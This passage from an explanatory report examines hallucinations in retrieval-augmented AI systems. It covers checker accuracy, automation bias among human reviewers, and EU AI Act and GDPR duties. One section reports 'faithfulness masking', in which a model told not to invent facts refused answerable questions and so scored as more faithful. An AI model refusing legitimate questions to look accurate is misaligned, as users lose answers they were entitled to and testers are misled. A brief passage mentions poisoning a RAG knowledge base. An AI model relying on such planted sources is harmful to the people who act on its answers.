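The claims about Amsterdam probably mattered more. According to the committee, the force's assessment of those events was the "tipping point" in its decision to recommend a ban. A police letter of 10 October, six days before the group's decision, already contained material from an AI search. Cooke notes that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but believes the commanders would have had them in mind. The police also had credible intelligence of threats to the visiting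 fans, including a call for local people to "arm themselves", so they might have recommended the ban even if they had not used Copilot.

Neither Cooke nor the committee ruled on whether the ban violated anyone's fundamental rights, and missing a football match is a far smaller loss than being sent back to persecution. The false claim about a match was also much easier to expose, because anyone could look up the fixture list. Establishing where the claim had come from still took press reports, two parliamentary hearings and an inspection with 20 interviews. An asylum applicant who suspects a similar error has only an interview transcript and a refusal letter to work from.

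## Can unsupported claims be caught before anyone relies on them?

Automatic checks can catch most unsupported claims before anyone relies on them, but they miss some and wrongly flag many supported ones. In the tests described below, they caught 78% to 91% of unsupported answers or claims and wrongly flagged 10% to 27% of supported ones. Human reviewers miss errors too, and citations can make people trust an answer without checking it.

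A careful system first tests whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question, then verifies the citations, compares each claim with the passages, and finally releases, flags or withholds the answer.

### Before the model answers

Models often guess when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, so the check that takes the least compute comes before the model writes anything. A second model can judge whether the context is sufficient, as Joren and colleagues define it, and the system can abstain if it is not.

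Another option is to discard passages with low search scores. Geissler and colleagues set the cut-off by conformal prediction, a statistical method that learns from past cases. They took questions whose correct passages they knew and chose the score that 90% of those passages exceeded. If no passage for a new question reaches that score, the system could abstain.

The 90% guarantee covers only the share of correct passages that the filter keeps, so irrelevant passages can still get through. It also holds only if new questions resemble the old ones and the search returns the correct passage. On two sets of financial questions, the search often missed the correct passage, and only 76% of questions in one set and 61% in the other had any passage above the cut-off.

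### Checking the citations

A prompt can require a citation for every factual sentence, and a simple program can then catch invented sources by comparing each cited document with the list of retrieved ones. On the open web, a person or program has to open the link. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, did this for 1,517 references from nine chatbots and gave the lowest scores for accuracy and relevance to any that were invented or inaccessible.

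A cited source may exist but not support the sentence, as with the Missouri decision that Lexis+ AI cited, so the system also has to compare the sentence with the passage it cites. If another retrieved passage supports the sentence, the system can keep it and correct the citation.

Some checks for unsupported claims don't need a language model. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a company paper, describes a program that searches the source passages for each value in the answer and checks that related figures add up. Such a program would catch an unsupported "60 days" if the passages mentioned only 30, but probably not if they also included a rule about another benefit that contained the number 60.

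### Checking each claim

After splitting the answer into claims, the system can check each one with an entailment model, a classifier trained on pairs of texts to estimate whether the first establishes the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note that the training pairs are usually single sentences, so some researchers compare documents sentence by sentence. A claim can then fail the check even though the document supports it, because the support is spread over several sentences.

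A second language model can read the whole context instead. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked a model whether the source supported each claim and used the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies:

P(support) = P("Yes") ÷ (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The system flagged claims that scored below 0.5.

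The table compares two checkers from this work with the classifier that Agnoli and colleagues used on Google's AI Overviews. In each case, human annotators decided what counted as unsupported.

| Items checked | Checker | Unsupported items caught | Supported items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 answers from RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B, trained for the task | 78% | 10% |
| 6,921 claims from the answers flagged above | Qwen-2.5-32B | 86% | 27% |
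| 100 cited statements from AI Overviews | HallOumi | 91% | 24% |

These checkers are small or old by current standards, and the strongest models may well do better. But the Llama detector was the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable output. RAGTruth's answers also come from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama-2, and a newer model's errors could be harder to spot.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels. Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from two datasets. The models matched the original labels 86% to 89% of the time, though a checker that approved every summary would have matched 82% in the larger dataset. Two of the researchers then re-examined cases where both models' answers differed from the original label, and they agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from the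 other. They had read the models' reasons first, which may have swayed them.

The re-annotation that Yu and colleagues reported suggests that RAGTruth's original labels may also have missed many hallucinations. Some of the claims that the Qwen checker appeared to flag wrongly may therefore be unsupported.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose the benefits assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 supported ones.

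| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsupported** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Supported** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are correct. Supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the supported claims produces more flags than catching four fifths of the unsupported ones. Of the 865 claims that the checker lets through, 10 are unsupported, which lowers the chance that a claim is unsupported from 5% before checking to about 1.2% in unflagged text.

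The Llama detector in the earlier table had almost the same two rates, yet 81% of its flags were right. The difference is that 35% of the RAGTruth answers contained a hallucination. An office can't assume that a checker's flags will be as reliable on its own system as they were on a benchmark, and the less often its assistant hallucinates, the larger the share of flags that will be false alarms.

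At three minutes a claim, a reviewer would need 6 hours and 45 minutes to check the 135 flagged claims, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. But seven in ten flags are false alarms, so she may start to dismiss flags quickly. If she wrongly dismisses a quarter of the 40 correct flags, another 10 unsupported claims get through, which doubles the number missed.

Moving the threshold changes how many errors the checker catches and how many false alarms it raises. Mulakkayala and colleagues tried several thresholds on the same 6,921 claims:

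| Flag if P(support) is below | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 79% | 19% | 46% |
| 0.50 | 86% | 27% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 91% | 39% | 33% |

Going from 0.10 to 0.90 catches 146 more unsupported claims but adds 1,119 false alarms, nearly eight for each extra catch. The extra checking could easily be worthwhile for drug doses but a waste of time for a museum guide.

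More generally, a claim is worth reviewing when:

p × r × h > c

Here p is the probability that the claim is unsupported, r is the probability that the reviewer corrects an unsupported claim, h is the harm if nobody corrects it, and c is the staff time the review takes. Suppose a review takes three minutes, the reviewer corrects 75% of unsupported claims, and a wrong office address does as much harm as losing 100 minutes of staff time. The office should then review addresses that are more than 4% likely to be unsupported. If a wrong deadline does ten times as much harm, the threshold for deadlines is 0.4%.

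The rule needs probabilities, but P(support) is only a score, so a claim that scores 0.10 does not necessarily have a 10% chance of being supported. The office would have to label some of its own answers, see how often claims with each score turn out to be unsupported, and then test its chosen threshold on different answers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* follows this practice by setting its threshold on RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers and keeping it fixed for the 2,700 test answers.

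### Deleting, rewriting or withholding

A system can also act on a flag without waiting for a reviewer. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three repairs on the 916 answers that their detector had flagged: deleting the claim, replacing it with source text, and having a model rewrite it. One answer stated that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could be sentenced to 15 years in prison, but only the possible prison term appeared in the source. Deleting the claim removed the prison term along with the invented date, while the other two repairs kept the prison term.

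Deletion removed the most unsupported material but kept only 64% of the original text, while rewriting kept 80%. As judged by three language models, deletion reduced the share of answers with unsupported content by 4 to 39 percentage points, and rewriting by 2 to 28. The three models ranked the methods in the same order, but their estimates differed so much that the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

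Repairs can also damage good answers. The system edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that human annotators had labelled clean. In one case, it replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu that was in the source but irrelevant to the point.

Withholding a doubtful output may be less safe than it seems, because people react to its absence. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure described in written cases. A diagnostic model, not a RAG system, provided predictions about three possible causes. For some clinicians, the researchers hid the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

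| What clinicians saw when the model was wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 62% | 31% |
| The wrong prediction | 50% | 41% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 42% |

Hiding wrong predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken the message to mean the patient did not have the condition, even though the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. A case handler could make the same mistake if the assistant declines to say whether late appeals are possible. A message such as "The retrieved rules do not cover late appeals; check the full regulation" would probably be safer than a blank space.

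### When refusing looks like accuracy

Developers often add an instruction such as "don't make it up" to the prompt. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested the downsides of doing this. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into a very long text based on Balzac's novels, then asked four models about facts that were in the text and facts that were not. In one prompt, they told the models to give the most logical answer the text supported. In the other, they also told them not to invent anything and to reply "Not mentioned" if the text had no answer.

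Each cell below gives the result without the extra instruction, then with it. "Faithfulness" is the share of questions about absent facts on which the model invented nothing.

| Model | Faithfulness | Stated facts found | Stated facts found at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 74% → 90% | 96% → 90% | 89% → 72% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 87% → 91% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 97% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 87% → 87% | 98% → 98% | 99% → 97% |
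| Claude-4.5-haiku | 83% → 82% | 79% → 79% | 68% → 67% |

The instruction made ChatGPT-5-mini look much more faithful, partly because the model refused to answer questions that the text did answer. At maximum length, its accuracy on questions that required an inference also fell from 88% to 68%. In one small test with ten facts clustered around the middle of the text, the model found six facts without the instruction and none with it, while its faithfulness score rose from 80% to 100%.

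Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking", since a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. An office that tested only unanswerable questions would choose such a model. DeepSeek's results show that the problem is not inevitable, since its faithfulness rose by more than four points while it lost less than one point on stated facts across all lengths. The models tested were inexpensive and read one enormous text without a search step, so the figures are more useful for deciding how to test a RAG system than for predicting how one will behave.

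### Predicting confidence and training for support

Some methods look for signs of trouble inside the model. While Llama-3-8B wrote an answer, Geissler and colleagues measured how much attention it paid to each retrieved passage:

lookback ratio = K × A(passage) ÷ (A(context) + A(answer so far))

A is the average attention per token, and K is the number of passages. A small classifier learned from these ratios to predict whether the finished answer was consistent with the context.

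Given one consistent and one inconsistent answer, the paper's classifier would rank them correctly up to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The abstract describes this as detecting inconsistent answers "with a chance of up to 77%", but the figure is not the share of inconsistent answers detected. Performance fell by up to 16% on other kinds of questions. A version that also included attention to the instructions and the question reached 82%, but the researchers recommend against it. They think it may have learned, for example, that financial questions often get inconsistent answers, which is little help in judging whether a particular answer has support.

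Training can reduce the number of unsupported claims that reach a checker. Jia and colleagues trained models with a reward that combines two scores:

reward = α × match with the correct answer − λ × hallucination risk

The constants α and λ set the weight of each part. On RAGTruth, 21% of the answers from a trained Qwen3-8B contained unsupported claims, compared with 32% under the best rival method. The difference was smaller for the older Llama2-13B, at 28% compared with 31%.

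The risk score comes from a small network that reads the model's internal activity and learned to separate true from false answers on a different set of questions. It does not compare the answer with the evidence. Training with this score therefore rewards an internal sign of truthfulness, which is associated with better support from the documents. Such a signal might also favour true statements that the documents don't contain.

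Better training of the assistant lowers the share of the checker's flags that are right. If a similar improvement cut the assistant's 50 unsupported claims to 33, the checker from the worked example would flag about 123 claims, and only 21% of those flags would be right. Fewer errors would reach applicants, but reviewers would find their work even more tedious.

### Do people catch the remaining errors?

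Human review is usually the last safeguard, and the law relies on it too, but the machine's answer influences the reviewer's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Because the experiment didn't involve a real product, these figures show how strong automation bias can be but don't measure how common it is.

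Language models can have the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians relied too readily on a leading model even when it was wrong. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. A reviewer can compare a claim with a passage much faster than she can reread a mammogram, so this should favour RAG, but only if she opens the passage.

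There is good evidence that citations increase trust, but much less evidence that they lead people to check the sources. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links made people trust the answers more, and invalid or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that even random citations raised trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though this could be partly because suspicious people are more likely to check.

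Few people seem to check references unless something prompts them. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students interacted with references most on ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. The sample is small, and a case handler whose job includes checking may be more diligent.

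People are also poor at spotting errors by reading alone. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Participants rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. One of the wrong answers gave the starting dose of a blood pressure drug as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Source icons and confidence labels made little difference. Participants saw only a screenshot, so the experiment measured their first impressions, not what they would find if they looked the answer up.

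Checking helps when people do it well. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, although they still trusted some wrong ones. Other research they review suggests that people look at evidence more often when the interface shows it beside the answer instead of behind a link. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that some people asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer, and that people treated a single agreeing source as enough.

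The wording of a warning matters too. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she would not need to. A flag that reads "no retrieved passage gives this deadline" is harder to misunderstand.

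None of these experiments tested case handlers reviewing RAG answers in their own field. An office could test its own reviewers by adding known unsupported claims to the answers they review and counting how many they catch. It should leave some of these claims unflagged, because reviewers may check less carefully when the checker has flagged nothing.

### Errors that no support check can catch

An error in the source passes all of these checks. If the assistant takes "60 days" from the old leaflet, the context is sufficient, the citation is real and the passage entails the claim. A more accurate checker would approve the claim with more confidence, because the leaflet does support it.

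A missing document can have the same result. Mala and colleagues list missing documents among the causes of hallucination, and a support check can catch what the model invents to fill the gap. But sometimes the remaining documents seem to answer the question. If a later amendment gives detained applicants only 10 days and nobody has added it to the knowledge base, the assistant will find the general rule and answer "30 days", which nothing in the retrieved context contradicts.

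Someone has to look outside the system to find these errors. The office could give every document an owner and a review date, and have a lawyer answer a sample of real questions by consulting the current law instead of the knowledge base. Comparing the lawyer's answers with the assistant's would reveal the outdated leaflet and the missing amendment if the sample included a question about each.

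## What does the law require of these systems before harm occurs?

EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to measure accuracy and reduce foreseeable risks, but it sets no maximum rate of unsupported claims. The main duties start on 2 December 2027, and many tools that summarise documents may be exempt. Data protection law already applies, but it is hard to use against a false statement that a model generates anew each time.

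### When is a RAG system high-risk?

Under the EU AI Act, the requirements depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Whether the system retrieves documents makes no difference. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that adding a human reviewer does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and there is no formal timetable for adopting them, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's note *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

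A general-purpose assistant can also be high-risk. If the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The exemption covers systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. It never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as reliability or behaviour.

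The draft guidelines apply these rules to several tools that could use RAG or summarise documents:

| Tool | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a case handler references to relevant laws and internal guidelines | Exempt | It supplies general information and does not evaluate the case |
| Answers legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits | High-risk | The answers materially influence the decision |
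| Summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits | Exempt | It only summarises, and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Writes neutral summaries of asylum interviews | Exempt | It prepares material without suggesting an outcome |
| Suggests to a judge how precedents apply to the facts of a case | High-risk | It helps with the central task of judging |
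| Searches and summarises published court decisions in a public database | Exempt | The tasks are narrow and procedural |
| Searches police evidence without judging its reliability | Outside the listed use | Searching is not evaluating |

The benefits assistant is a borderline case for high-risk classification. A question about the appeal deadline concerns a general rule and arguably does not concern eligibility for a benefit. If the software company sells the assistant only for questions like this, it may have no high-risk duties, although a wrong answer could still make an applicant miss her chance to appeal. If the same product also advises on whether a particular applicant qualifies, the whole product is likely to be high-risk, because the European Commission assesses connected functions together.

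Some police uses also fall outside the list. The entry on evidence covers only tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence during a criminal investigation or prosecution. West Midlands Police used Copilot to research the history of visiting football fans. Even if the force were in the EU, that use would not obviously match this entry or any other.

### Can a summariser that invents things keep its exemption?

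Under the draft guidelines, a tool that summarises asylum interviews loses its exemption if it goes beyond a neutral summary, for example by "introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements". This condition is very close to groundedness. Read literally, it covers unsupported claims, such as a second arrest that the applicant never mentioned.

A provider could reply that Article 6(3) concerns what a system is intended to do, and a summariser is not intended to invent arrests. On this view, the guidelines exclude from the exemption tools designed to add something, such as background research, while an occasional invention is a malfunction that does not change the classification. The provider could add that otherwise almost no summariser based on a language model could be exempt, and the example in the guidelines would be pointless.

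The opposing argument is that exempt systems are supposed to have no material influence on the outcome, and a provider that knows its summaries often contain inventions can hardly claim that they have none. The European Commission wants the conditions for exemption interpreted in light of that purpose, and narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. In Britain, where the Act does not apply, 22% of the asylum summaries that the Home Office checked after launch failed, though some may only have left things out. The draft sets no rate of invention at which a summariser stops being neutral, so a court would have to decide.

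A provider claiming the exemption can classify its summariser as harmless without finding out how often it hallucinates. The provider must write down the system's purpose, the condition that applies and why the system does no profiling, and must register the system in an EU database. It does not have to report an error rate, and the exemption releases it from the duties that would have made it measure one.

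National authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But outsiders may struggle to alert them. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency notes in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that transparency about these registrations is limited for policing, migration and asylum.

The best defence of the exemption is that the official still reads the original. This is an explicit condition for the tool that summarises medical reports. If the case handler reviews those reports, she can catch an invented diagnosis before it affects anyone. But the exemption depends on how the provider says people will use the tool, and actual use may differ. British caseworkers who had a summary reviewed interview transcripts 32% faster, which may mean they read less of them. FRA asked for a narrow exemption because "seemingly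 supportive technologies can still significantly influence decision-making".

### What must providers and deployers do?

If a system is high-risk, several duties bear on unsupported claims:

| Article | Who | Main duty | What it could mean for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | Test how often it invents a deadline when no passage gives one |
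| 13 | Provider | Tell deployers how accurate the system is and what makes it less accurate | Warn that errors rise when documents are missing or out of date |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it and resist automation bias | Show the retrieved passage beside each claim |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy | Publish test results for questions like the office's own |
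| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs | Give case handlers the time and authority to reject an answer |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Ask what happens to applicants who receive a wrong deadline |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a decision when an affected person asks | Tell a refused applicant how the office used the assistant |

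Compliance guidance often links hallucination to Articles 9, 13 and 15. The link is sound, although the word appears in none of them. Unsupported claims are a known problem with language models, so a provider could not plausibly call them unforeseeable under Article 9. They also affect how far a deployer can rely on an answer, which is the subject of Article 13, and many are false, which makes Article 15 relevant. Articles 14 and 26 matter just as much, because the harm depends on whether a case handler notices the error.

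Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. An asylum applicant who knows that the office used an assistant can at least ask what it wrote. If the tool is exempt, the Act does not require the office to tell the applicant, who might never learn of the summary.

Deployers must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. To investigate the "60 days" answer, the office would need the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. The Act requires logs that help identify risks, but it does not expressly require logs for this kind of system to contain all three. An office could add that requirement to its contract with the software company.

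The right to an explanation in Article 86 has similar limits. It covers the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision, but does not clearly entitle anyone to a copy of the AI summary. If a case handler does not realise that a false sentence in the summary made him doubt the applicant, his honest explanation will not mention that sentence.

People can also complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. According to the annotated text *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most of their duties.

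### How accurate is accurate enough?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare in the system's instructions the accuracy levels and the metrics it used, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article sets no accuracy percentage and does not mention groundedness, faithfulness or support from documents.

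The Act does not define accuracy either. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the article's main terms are not clearly defined. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A museum guide and a benefits assistant can therefore have different acceptable error rates, and a rate that is acceptable in 2027 may be too high by 2030.

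This leaves the provider a wide choice of what to report. The providers of A and B, the hypothetical assistants compared earlier, could both declare 93.5% accuracy, and the office would not learn that one system needs better documents and the other a better model. A provider could also count answers instead of claims, or leave out the questions on which the system abstained.

A provider may also report groundedness, and it has a reason to, because Article 9 requires it to choose, before testing, metrics and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose. The Act doesn't specify a metric, but a market surveillance authority could reasonably object if a tool meant to answer from an office's documents were tested without measuring whether its answers come from those documents.

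Existing guidance does not set a numerical accuracy threshold either. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, includes checks on whether a system's error rates are on record and whether its accuracy thresholds suit its intended use. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to support that work by connecting Article 15's legal terms with machine learning research.

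Harmonised standards could eventually be more specific. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the European Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. They were late, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties in July 2026. The draft guidelines cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidance on the requirements. Providers have no official groundedness threshold to meet until a standard or that guidance sets one.

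Article 15 also covers attacks. One of its examples is data poisoning, which it describes as manipulating the training data. That description does not include planting a false leaflet in a RAG system's knowledge base, but the article's more general duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its outputs probably does.

### Is changing the knowledge base a "substantial modification"?

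A change to a high-risk system is usually not a substantial modification, but a large or unplanned one could be. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A deployer that makes such a modification can also take on the duties of a provider.

Under Article 3(23), a change after a system is on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For the benefits assistant, the test might work like this:

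| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Staff replace the old leaflet with the current rule | Not substantial, since any sensible provider plans for updates |
| The office adds a new benefit, following the provider's procedure and repeating the tests | Probably not substantial |
| The office imports thousands of unchecked circulars, and accuracy falls sharply | Possibly substantial, if the provider did not plan for it |
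| The office lets the assistant search the open web | Probably substantial, because anyone could then write its sources |
| The office adds medical guidance and uses the assistant to judge who is too ill to work | Probably substantial, because the purpose has changed |

These are interpretations of the definition, not official examples. The European Commission is preparing guidelines on when deployers and others become providers, which may settle some of them.

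A very strict reading that required another assessment for every new document would also backfire, because offices would put off updates and leave outdated leaflets in place. A very loose one would let a provider test its assistant on 50 clean documents and sell it for use with 50,000 messy ones. The sensible course is for the provider to specify in advance what kinds of documents the office may add, who must approve them, and which tests to repeat afterwards.

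Even when a change is not substantial, Article 26 separately requires deployers to ensure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and bases its output on, which seems to include retrieved passages. An office that manages its own knowledge base would then have to keep it relevant, which arguably means removing rules that no longer apply. But the duty does not expressly require documents to be correct or current.

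### When do the duties start?

The high-risk duties were originally going to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to two later dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, asylum, policing and the courts.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A tool that writes medical notes could belong here if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment.

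A provider that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. According to the European Commission, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office could therefore use an older assistant that does not meet the duties for more than two and a half years after they begin for new systems.

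A system loses this grace period if its design changes significantly, which is a different test from the one for a substantial modification. Replacing the contents of a knowledge base does not appear to change the design, so an old assistant might keep its grace period even if all its original documents were replaced.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 may already apply, because the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so an applicant who asked for an explanation today would have trouble proving that she was entitled to one.

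Providers and deployers of AI, including the office, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. This duty applies whether or not the office's assistant is high-risk. The Omnibus weakened the duty, and the European Union made clear that providers and deployers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. An office could comply with a short course that explains why a case handler should open the cited passage.

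### How do developers and users assess rights risks now?

The Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed 38 providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. They worked on asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, and the examples came from Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias.

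They often overlooked the rights most relevant to their own work. Nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right to a defence. In the benefits office, a similar assessment might confirm that the assistant stores personal data securely and treats men and women alike, but leave out the risk that a wrong deadline could deprive someone of an appeal. FRA therefore recommends that official guidance always cover access to an effective remedy, along with privacy and discrimination.

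The interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, but FRA warns that it cannot be the only safeguard, because people defer to AI outputs and have biases of their own. Interviewees also disagreed about whether their systems were high-risk, sometimes when discussing the same system. This is worrying because providers decide for themselves whether the Article 6(3) exemption applies, and most providers of Annex III systems will also carry out their own conformity assessments.

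The sample was small, and the interviews took place before the duties applied and before the Commission published its draft guidelines. The findings are therefore better evidence of how much help organisations need than of how they will behave in 2028. Some interviewees wanted templates or training, and several thought the Act would help providers build better systems.

Article 27 should make some of these gaps easier to notice. Before first using a high-risk system, a public body will have to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this will affect, what specific harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if that harm occurs. For the benefits assistant, a useful plan would include a way to find everyone who received the wrong deadline and reopen their cases.

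### Correcting a statement that no record contains

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applies to AI systems that process personal data, whether or not they are high-risk. The Omnibus does not affect it. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People can demand correction under Article 16 and, in some circumstances, erasure under Article 17. Separate rules for the police also require them to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible.

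Accuracy under the GDPR means agreement with the facts, not with the retrieved documents. If the applicant's file wrongly records that she missed an assessment, a summary that faithfully repeats this is inaccurate. The GDPR therefore covers errors copied from a source as well as fabricated ones. It does so only when the statement is about a person, and a wrong appeal deadline is not personal data in itself.

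How easily the applicant can have the error corrected depends on where it is:

| Where the false statement is | What the office can do |
|---|---|
| In a document in her file | Correct the document and update the search index |
| In a saved AI summary | Correct or delete the summary, and tell anyone who received it |
| Only in an answer that nobody saved | Very little, since no record remains to correct |
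| Nowhere until the model generates it | Block the statement or change the system, without being sure that it won't return |

The last case is the hardest because her file correctly shows that she attended, so there is nothing in it to fix. The office can delete the false summary, but the model may repeat the claim in a later one. If each new summary has a 5% chance of repeating it, the chance that at least one of the next 20 will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Adding a prominent note to the file that she attended on a particular date would make a correct summary more likely but would not guarantee one.

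The office creates a different danger if it saves the summary in her file, because the assistant may later search that file and retrieve its own unsupported claim as evidence. The next summary would then repeat the claim faithfully, and a groundedness check would pass it because the error is now in the source. Marking AI summaries clearly and keeping them out of the search index would prevent this.

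In April 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying it was unable to. It said it also could not block the date without blocking all other information about him. In a RAG system, staff can at least correct the source documents, but this helps only if the model follows them.

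Germany's data protection authorities took a similar view in their October 2025 joint guidance on RAG. In their view, retrieval can make answers more accurate and easier to trace, but it does not fix problems in the underlying language model. The benefits office therefore has to handle a correction request in two steps. Staff can correct the documents and rebuild the index themselves. They then have to test whether the model still produces the false statement, and if it does, they need the provider's help.

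### A different approach in China

China regulates the accuracy of generated content more directly. The April 2023 draft of its generative AI rules would have required this content to be true and accurate, which no provider could have guaranteed. The final version, in force since August 2023, instead requires providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. Like Article 15 of the EU AI Act, it sets no maximum error rate.

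China's rules and the EU AI Act differ mainly in which systems they cover. China's rules apply to services that companies offer to the public, whatever people use them for, so a public chatbot that answers questions about benefits would have to meet the accuracy duty. An assistant that only case handlers use would probably fall outside them. Under the EU AI Act, the internal assistant could be covered because it helps to decide who receives a benefit, while the public chatbot could fall outside the rules because it may only provide general information.

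## Who is liable when an unsupported claim causes harm?

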